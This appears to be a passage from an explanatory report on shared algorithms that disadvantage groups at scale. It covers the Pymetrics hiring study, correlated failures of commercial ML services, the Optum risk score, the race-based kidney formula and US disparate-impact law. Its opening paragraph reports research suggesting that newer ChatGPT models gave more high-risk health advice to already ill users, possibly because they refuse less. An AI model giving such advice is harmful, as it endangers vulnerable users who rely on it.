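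New versions can also spread new errors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of health conversations rated high-risk, without considering the user's profile, rose with each major ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The share fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though that model had served few of the conversations. They could not establish the cause, but suggest that newer models may refuse less and answer more. If so, a change that reduced wrongful refusals for everyone may also have led to more unsafe advice for people who were already ill.

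## What records of deployed hiring algorithms show

The hiring experiments so far used invented applicants or put real CVs through simulated markets. Evidence about real job-seekers is scarcer because vendors and employers rarely share their records with outsiders. The largest exception is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a 2026 study by Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana, Kathleen Creel, Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang. The vendor Pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information before publication, but it could not veto or edit their findings.

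### How Pymetrics scored applicants

An employer that uses Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure processing speed, trust, planning and tolerance for risk. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. A model built for the position then turns an applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1, and Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5. It declines to recommend 41.8% of applications on average. A position attracts about 2,400 applications, too many for staff to read, so the researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. This is an approximation, since some clients see scores in three or five bands instead of two.

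To build a model, Pymetrics compares the game records of at least 50 people who already do the job for that employer with random profiles from its own database, and the model learns what distinguishes the current staff. If most of the staff belong to one racial group, habits of play common in that group could count in an applicant's favour, even though the model has no information about race. Bana told Smith that the games probably pick up behaviour that is a proxy for race, but called this a guess. The researchers had no data on the make-up of the employers' workforces.

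Pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for any further application within 330 days. Someone who plays badly once will therefore have the same results at every Pymetrics client they apply to in that period. The outcome can still differ between employers, because their models weigh the results differently. But 42 models scored applicants for positions at more than one company, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model from the same results would get exactly the same score.

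### How pooled figures hide a disparity

Pymetrics staff had previously published selection rates pooled across all their clients' applications, and found no gap large enough to attract scrutiny under US law. The new study's pooled data show the same result. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 52.5% from Black people (an impact ratio of 0.90) and 53.3% from Asian people (an impact ratio of 0.91).

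A pooled ratio can look acceptable even if some positions have large gaps and no position favours the disadvantaged group. In this invented example, the two groups are treated alike for the warehouse job but not for the finance job.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 1.00 |
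| Finance job | 400 of 800 (50%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) | 0.95 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, but pooling the results across jobs hides this because more of the Black applicants applied for the job where the algorithm recommends most people.

The researchers therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. They tested a position for a group only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

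| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| The same, without the correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Group's applications that went to the flagged positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) | 2,081 (1.6%) | 5,232 (0.8%) |
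| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The percentages for people and applications are also easy to confuse. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary the researchers wrote for Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions. In the full study, 26% is the share of applications and 31% is the share of people.

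About a tenth of the positions were flagged, and they received a quarter of Black people's applications. This is partly because a gap needs a large number of applicants to reach statistical significance, so a popular position is more likely to be flagged than a small one with the same gap. The flagged positions received about 490 applications each from Black people, while the other tested positions received no more than about 170 on average. Some of those smaller positions may have gaps that the test could not detect.

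If Pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the flagged positions as often as the most selected group there, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed. For Asian applicants the figure is 29,320. The 11,513 applications are 7.45% of all applications from Black people, so passing them would have raised the pooled Black selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the White rate. Black applicants must therefore have done relatively well at other positions, or applied more often to positions where Pymetrics recommended most people, or the most selected group at the flagged positions was often not White. The published figures do not show which of these explanations apply, but any of them would make the pooled ratio a poor guide to individual positions.

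Grouping positions by occupation hides adverse impact in individual positions nearly as much as pooling them all does. Eight of the 48 computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with two of 64 sales positions, yet the average impact ratio for both occupations was above 0.8. Only architecture and engineering had an average below 0.8, and that was based on ten or fewer positions. New York City's audit law does not solve this problem, since the official guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers.

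Splitting the groups by both race and gender makes the result look worse. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Some of that increase comes from the measure itself, because the researchers compared each group with the best-performing combination of race and gender, and the best rate is likely to be higher when there are more groups. Gender alone mattered little, with adverse impact on women in only 17 positions and on men in one.

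These gaps arose even though Pymetrics tries to prevent them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics funded that audit, and four of its eight authors worked for the company. Both results can be right, because a model that treats groups equally in testing may not do so if later applicants play differently from the people in the test data. Bana told Smith that the gaps were a surprise, since the company's published audits had made it look like an example of best practice. Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

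### Rejection from every position

The researchers also counted how many people Pymetrics rejected for every position they tried. To judge whether that number was high, they compared it with the independence baseline. The ten-employer example assumed that every employer rejects the same share of a group, but real positions have different rates and people apply to different sets of them. For *N* people who each make the same number of applications, the baseline is

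baseline = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − *s*ⱼ)

where *s*ⱼ is the selection rate of position *j*. The product runs over the positions that person *i* applied to, and the sum runs over all *N* people. For somebody who applies to three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants, the product is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. The baseline is the average of these products. The observed rate is simply the share of the *N* people who got no recommendation.

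The share of applicants rejected every time was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who made four applications, about 3,600 (10%) were rejected every time. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 1,100 (0.418⁴, or 3%) would have been. Of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications, 4% were rejected every time, compared with fewer than two in 10,000 by the same rough calculation. The 4% figure has received the most attention, but it represents only about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable and covers many more people.

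"Every position" here means every position in the Pymetrics records. The same people may have found work through employers that use other software. The study also can't measure repeated rejection for the 84% of applicants who appear in the records only once.

Identical models explain little of the excess. Few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Applicants also seem to have rarely been evaluated by the same model for several positions at one employer, even though the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. The average applicant made 1.24 applications, and the people the researchers later sampled for a simulation had been evaluated by an average of 1.23 models. The excess seems to come mainly from models that are similar but not identical. These models evaluate the same stored results from the same twelve games, and Pymetrics trained them against profiles from the same database.

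Some of the excess could also be justified, since separate recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The study had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predict job performance, so it cannot establish how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. This limitation matters less for the racial gaps, because under US law a gap can be enough to start an investigation whatever the applicants' qualifications.

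### A field experiment as the comparison

To check whether independence is realistic when employers do not share a vendor, the researchers used the field experiment with 83,000 invented applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 firms, with each firm's jobs in different counties. They sent most jobs four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.92, so the pooled result also passes the four-fifths rule, although Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms that very probably discriminated against Black applicants.

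The experiment sent each firm a different set of applicants, so nobody applied more than once with the same CV. The Pymetrics researchers therefore treated applications as coming from one person if the name, race, gender, age band and a few other details matched. The baseline then implied that 57.7% of people with two applications would hear from neither employer, and 58.2% did. Among the 124 people with ten applications, it implied that 6.4% would hear from no employer, and 3.2% did. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

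The researchers conclude that the excess in the Pymetrics data may be distinctive of systems in which one vendor assesses everybody. Three features of Kline and colleagues' experiment weaken the comparison behind this conclusion. The experimenters drew work histories and schools at random for each application, so a "person" in this analysis keeps the same name but not the same ability, and two employers could hardly agree that such a person was a weak candidate. Where a firm required a personality test, the experimenters filled it in so that the applicant would pass, which removed the stage most like the Pymetrics games. And 83 of the 108 firms ran their hiring websites through outside providers, some of which offer automated screening, so the experiment does not represent a labour market without shared software.

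The contact rate, about 24%, was also lower than the Pymetrics pass rate of 58%, but this does not explain the contrast, because the baseline already accounts for each employer's rate. A cleaner test would follow the same real people across employers that use different vendors, but no single vendor has that data.

In the field experiment, firms that contacted applicants from only a few phone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring, had much smaller racial gaps than firms where many offices made their own calls. Kline and colleagues suggest that rules may have replaced the discretion of individual staff at the centralised firms. The finding is a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that more independent decision-makers would be fairer. The racial gap varied more between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, than between outside providers, with a standard deviation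 of 0.6.

### How many applications would be enough

Applicants might avoid systemic rejection by applying more widely. Hiring records don't include results for positions a person never applied to, but those results can be simulated because the software gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. The researchers therefore asked Pymetrics to run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through the 495 models it could still use, and got results for 939 applicants. None of them was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant passed 52 models, or 11%.

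Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers listed for each person only the models that had assessed someone who applied to one of the same positions, reasoning that such people probably want similar work. The lists averaged 145 models. The researchers then drew models at random from each list and counted how often the person failed with all of them. This rate fell below 0.1% with 25 models. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

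By this measure, an extra application to a Pymetrics client was worth about 40% of an independent one. This figure summarizes the correlation but is not practical advice, since only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants made 20 or more applications through Pymetrics. A recommendation also leads only to human review, so getting an interview would take more applications. The simulation is evidence against the idea that one vendor can permanently shut people out, at least when its models differ as much as these did. If every position had used the same model, the number of applications would have made no difference.

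### What the Pymetrics records leave open

The study finds that the models for some positions recommend Black applicants much less often than other applicants, and that some people are rejected everywhere they apply. It does not report systemic rejection by race, and nobody has shown that Black applicants are over-represented among the people rejected everywhere. They probably are, because if decisions were independent and made at the pooled selection rates, 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of White applicants would be rejected four times in a row. But the real rates depend on which positions each person applied to and on how strongly the models agree about members of each group.

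The records may cover enough people to answer the question for those who made a few applications. If repeat applicants were as likely as others to describe themselves as Black, about 1,300 of the people with four applications did so, but only about 19 of those with ten, which is too few to compare.

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, mainly because each employer decides whether Pymetrics may ask. The researchers reasonably expect their totals to be too low, since they could not count affected people who did not state their race or test positions where too few applicants did. The percentages could be wrong in either direction, because employers that allow the question may differ from those that do not.

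More than half of the applicants did not state a country, only 16% said they lived in the United States, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is therefore used here as a common measure, and many of the flagged positions may not be covered by the US law it comes from.

Pymetrics is also an unusual vendor because it scores games, while most screening software evaluates CVs or recorded interviews. A model that evaluates CVs may agree with other models more or less often than one that scores games. The records end in 2022, before nearly all the language models in the experiments described earlier existed. A company that shares its data voluntarily may also be more careful than its competitors, so other vendors could have larger gaps, but nobody outside those companies can check.

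### Errors that competing services share

The Pymetrics records contain no right answers, so they do not show which rejections were mistaken. An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), could count mistakes because it used test sets with known answers. It examined prediction services that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sell to other businesses, comparing three competing services on each of three tasks. The comparison covered eleven test sets and used predictions from 2020 to 2022. The table applies the independence baseline to three of the sets by multiplying the services' error rates.

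| Task and test set | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Naming the emotion on a face (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging whether a text is positive (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In all eleven sets, the three services failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The services come from different companies, so the concern is not limited to clients of a single vendor. However, the data were speech clips, photographs and texts, not hiring decisions.

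Improvements to one company's service did little for the cases that all three companies got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI texts fell by 2.5 percentage points. Amazon corrected 78 texts that all three services had misjudged, but it began to misjudge 78 others that its two competitors already got wrong, so the number of shared failures stayed the same. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, only about 10% of the gains were on cases that the other two services had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the room for improvement. The improvements therefore helped customers who could already switch to a working competitor more than those who could not.

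Some cases are harder than others. In one set of face photographs, each labelled by ten people, the services failed together more often when the labellers disagreed, but they also failed on photographs that nearly everybody labelled the same way. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly three and a half times as error-prone as the average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. They suspect that shared training data and methods also contribute, but could not test this because the companies disclose so little about their systems.

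Toups and colleagues also measured shared failure by race, or at least by skin tone, which the Pymetrics study did not. They used 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy showing whether the lesion was malignant, to compare two well-known diagnostic models with two board-certified dermatologists. The dermatologists were right or wrong together more often than the models were, which suggests that correlated outcomes are not unique to algorithms.

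The dermatologists agreed with each other to about the same extent for every skin tone, but the models' agreement varied. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicts on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The size of that difference is uncertain because the comparison used two models and a few hundred photographs. If the estimate is right, a second opinion from the other model would have caught errors for light-skinned patients about as well as an independent check, but would have helped dark-skinned patients noticeably less.

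## Two medical formulas that disadvantaged Black patients nationwide

Medical records, unlike most hiring records, can show which decisions were mistakes because they include later diagnoses and test results for patients who were passed over. Researchers have used them to document two formulas that US hospitals relied on for years and that disadvantaged Black patients. Both cases involved real patients, unlike the experiments on medical advice from chat assistants. One formula did not use race, and the other explicitly adjusted for it.

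### A risk score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these products, made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth. It calculated a score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, leaving out race. At the hospital they studied, a score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

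The score predicted how much the patient's care would cost the following year. Predicting cost was reasonable because the programmes partly aim to save money, sicker patients generally cost more, and insurance claims record costs precisely, whereas no single number measures health. It was also the usual choice. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used products, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

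Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Checking how well the score predicted costs would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

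Black patients received less care than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the paper suggests other causes, including transport, the demands of work, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to have the same predicted cost, and predicting cost more accurately would not have changed that.

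To measure the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps never brought in sick White patients from below the line, so a score that ranked everyone by illness would probably select fewer Black patients. A second experiment better shows the effect of correcting the target. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted.

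| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs incurred by the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those flagged for the programme. The illness model was better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so which model is more accurate depends on the programme's purpose.

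Doctors made the final decision about most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if it had picked the patients predicted to be sickest.

By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. That figure covers all such products, and nobody has published how many people this one scored. The other leading products also predicted cost, so a hospital that switched vendors would probably have ended up with a tool that had the same bias.

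After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients in the company's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted illness with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company evidently had enough data to find the problem itself, but it had been testing the score against cost.

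The 84% is a test result, not a measured change in who received care, because the manufacturer was still planning to put the improvement into a future version when the study appeared. New York regulators told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to a letter quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

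### A kidney formula with a multiplier for race

Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that converts the blood level of creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove, into an *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. In 1999, researchers modified the formula to raise the result for Black patients. They relied on studies that included few Black people and on a mistaken theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). One widely used formula multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21, and a later one by 1.159.

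The multiplier mattered most near an eGFR of 20. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to that level, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Otherwise their time starts when they go on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. For a hypothetical 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the table shows the results of the 2009 formula with the 1.159 multiplier and the race-free formula that replaced it in 2021.

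| Formula | Calculation | eGFR | Can he start to build up waiting time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, if he is not Black | 141 × (3.7/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^50 | 18.0 | Yes |
| 2009, if he is Black | The same, × 1.159 | 20.8 | No |
| 2021, whatever his race | 142 × (3.7/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 | 19.1 | Yes |

Under the 2009 formula, a Black patient with an eGFR of 20 would have had an eGFR of 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159) if he were not Black. If his eGFR fell by two points a year, he would start waiting for a transplant about 1.4 years later than a White patient with identical results. With the older multiplier of 1.21, the delay would be about 1.7 years, and a slower decline would make it longer. The higher estimate could also delay his referral to a specialist, and some patients reached dialysis before they were on the transplant list.

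The delay added to an existing burden, because Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure. The risk score may also have affected some of the same people, since it gave Black patients with worse kidney disease the same scores as healthier White patients. Neither line of research followed patients through both formulas, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

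In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. In 2021 it recommended the race-free formula, which uses only creatinine, age and sex. Researchers refitted the formula instead of just deleting the multiplier, so the estimate for a patient who is not Black can rise. In the example it rises from 18.0 to 19.1, so such patients now start waiting slightly later.

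### Giving back the lost waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the US transplant list, banned formulas that include race from decisions about the list. The ban did not correct the records of Black candidates whose waiting time had already started late, so in January 2023 the network ordered every kidney programme to search its list for them. A candidate qualified if an old test had put their eGFR (estimated kidney function) above 20 and a formula without race would have put it at 20 or below. Programmes had a year to find the records and apply for the lost waiting time.

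By the deadline, all 230 active programmes had told the network that they had complied, according to Howell's *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (2024). The network had credited 13,528 patients. The latest count comes from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, summarised in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit totalling 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years each, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. Some patients gained much more than the median. Good Morning America reported that the start of one patient's waiting time moved from April 2019 under the old formula to 2015 under the new one.

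Khazanchi and colleagues found that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the order took effect. It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 a month, but the rate for other candidates fell equally fast, so the decline does not suggest that the benefit wore off.

Donated kidneys are scarce, so the correction could have lowered the transplant rate for other patients, but the study found no significant change in their rate. Other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1, so if every extra transplant had come at their expense, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. Plausible estimates range from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so they may have lost some transplants, although growth in the total number of transplants would have reduced any loss.

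Official figures for the two years before and after the 2022 ban also point to a modest improvement. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) shows that the share of transplants that went to Black patients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and the share of Black candidates who joined the list before dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. The new rules may not explain all of the improvement. A Black candidate's chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose by 3.2 percentage points, but it rose about as much for Asian candidates, whom the multiplier had never affected. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every racial group.

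In the first year, programmes obtained credit for only 32% of Black candidates' listings, according to CU Anschutz. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some people may never have had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals may have had more staff to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that of 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre, 109 received credit, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

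The network has since tightened the order, requiring programmes to record which sources they search and to tell each candidate whether they found evidence, according to Poff (2025) in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*. In February 2026, a Black veteran won the right to proceed with a civil rights suit over the delay, Caulder (2026) reports in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*. A federal judge was also considering a class action against the network's operator and the hospital Cedars-Sinai, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

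### Why one correction could reach so many people

The kidney formula used race openly. Laboratories typically printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, yet the adjustment lasted 22 years. The fault in the risk score was much harder to see, but researchers exposed it within six years of the earliest data they examined. They could do so because one hospital gave them the scores, the claims behind them and data on the patients' later health. Evidently, people may not question a rule even when it is public, and outsiders can find faults in a secret one if they get the right data.

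Doctors could not easily have discovered either problem from their own patients. An eGFR of 20.8 looks like an ordinary result just above the cutoff, and a risk score doesn't show what score an equally sick patient of another race would get. As in hiring, the pattern appears only across many people's records, and finding it here also required a different measure from the one the formula uses.

Once the faults were known, the shared rule made them easier to correct. Changing one formula and one listing policy altered the treatment of new candidates at every transplant programme in the country on the same day. Because the old rule was fixed and known, hospitals could also recalculate what each past result should have been. They could not have done this if thousands of doctors had each underestimated Black patients' illness to a different degree.

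How easily each formula could be corrected also depended on who had authority over it. The transplant network could give orders to every programme, whereas Optum could change only its own product, and other vendors that predicted cost would each have had to change theirs. Medicine's other race-based tools have no single owner either. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes specialties and institutions still abandoning them separately, five years after the kidney formula changed. Even with a central order, 230 programmes had to search for old blood tests to restore patients' lost waiting time, and the correction came too late for people who had died waiting.

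Researchers cannot estimate from these cases how often widely used rules burden one group. The cases are well known because researchers found harm, and no one has counted the formulas that researchers checked and found to be fair. But Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to a commercial product, and most proprietary rules have never had such a check, so similar harms could be going unnoticed. Estimating how common they are would require a sample of widely used formulas chosen before researchers knew the results.

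## How disparate-impact law proves harm to a group

Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the hospital risk score by comparing its effects on two groups of patients, without needing to know whether anyone had meant to disadvantage Black people. In the United States, a rejected job applicant can use the same kind of evidence in court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers practices that hold everyone to the same standard but exclude one group more than another without a good reason. Lawyers call this theory *disparate impact*, as opposed to *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination.

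Disparate-impact law suits software because no one has to prove intent. But courts apply it to specific practices of individual employers, and some burdens from copied rules appear only in the combined decisions of many employers.

### From a diploma requirement to a three-step test

Disparate-impact theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company had let Black employees work only in its labour department. From 1965, employees who wanted to transfer out of that department needed a high-school diploma or passing grades on two aptitude tests, and new hires in other departments needed both. These rules excluded far more Black people than White people, and nothing showed that they had much to do with job performance. The testing rule began on the day Title VII took effect, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under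 Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion that is highly critical of the doctrine. The lower courts nevertheless found no intent to discriminate.

The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. It held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". In 1973 it explained that *Griggs* aimed to stop poor childhood schooling from becoming "a cumulative and invidious burden" for life, and it repeated the passage in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Environmental regulators who assess cumulative burden have a similar concern, but the remedy in *Griggs* applied only to one company's rules.

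Some courts had applied disparate-impact analysis only to tests and other fixed requirements. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, was denied several promotions that supervisors awarded at their discretion. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the analysis also covers discretionary decisions. An employer therefore cannot avoid it merely by having a recruiter make the final decision after the software gives its advice.

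Decisions left to individual managers remain harder to challenge on a large scale than decisions made by one rule. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as one class, largely because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. A single scoring program would give such a class the common practice it lacked, and in this respect using one rule everywhere makes discrimination easier to prove.

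*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made these suits much harder to win by requiring the employer only to produce evidence of a business reason and leaving workers to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and put the burden of persuasion back on the employer. The table shows the resulting test.

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove |
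|---|---|---|
| Impact | The person suing | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin |
| Justification | The employer | The practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity |
| Alternative | The person suing | The employer refuses to adopt another practice that would meet its needs with a smaller impact |

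A plaintiff must identify a particular practice, which could be difficult if a model combines thousands of measurements that nobody can disentangle. The 1991 amendment lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated.

The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about where Texas awarded tax credits for low-income housing. The doctrine can therefore reach software that screens tenants or mortgage applicants. The Court also set a "robust causality requirement", which means the defendant's own policy must have caused the disparity.

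Software makes part of this proof easy, because a vendor's records contain every applicant's score and result. It is harder to decide what counts as the cause of a gap between groups. Duke Power had not created unequal schools, but the Court still held it responsible for a diploma rule that brought their effects into its workforce. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the causality requirement more strictly, saying that the practice itself, not "external factors", must have caused the gap. On that reading, a vendor whose games gave cautious people lower scores might blame the gap on the poverty that made them cautious.

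### Measuring the gap

*Teal* concerned a written examination that Connecticut gave in 1978 to employees who wanted to become permanent welfare supervisors. Among Black candidates, 54.17% passed (26 of 48), compared with 79.54% of White candidates (206 of 259). The impact ratio is 54.17/79.54, or 0.68, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

A gap can also be an accident, particularly when few people take a test. The usual check is the significance test that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* applied to each position:

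z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In *Teal*, p is 232/307, or 0.756. The difference in rates is 0.2537, the expression under the square root is 0.00456, and z is 0.2537/0.0675, or about 3.8. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap with a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time, and a gap as large as Connecticut's would be much rarer.

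The test depends on the number of applicants, but the impact ratio does not. The table uses the earlier example of an invented employer that selects 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

| Applicants in each group | Gap in people selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.83 | 44.9 |

The same hiring rule can produce a gap that an employer could plausibly blame on chance with 100 applicants in each group, but not with 200. Even the gap between selection rates of 50% and 48%, an impact ratio of 0.96, becomes statistically significant at about 4,800 applicants per group. A widely used system will therefore almost always have statistically significant gaps, and the main dispute will be about whether they are large enough to matter.

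The four-fifths rule is one test of whether a difference in selection rates is large enough to show adverse impact, but it has never been a legal limit. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is below 0.8. Smaller gaps can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are small. The lead opinion in *Watson* called the rule no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. An employer can therefore lose a case with a ratio of 0.83 or win one with a ratio of 0.75.

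The Guidelines also have weak legal status. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, acknowledges that it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. It plans to rescind the Guidelines as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026 in its agenda, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII, so people could still sue and use the same statistics.

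Testing many positions for adverse impact can produce false alarms. When the Pymetrics researchers corrected for this, their list of positions with adverse impact became shorter. They note that the uncorrected list may be just as relevant to enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate.

### Why a fair total does not excuse an unfair step

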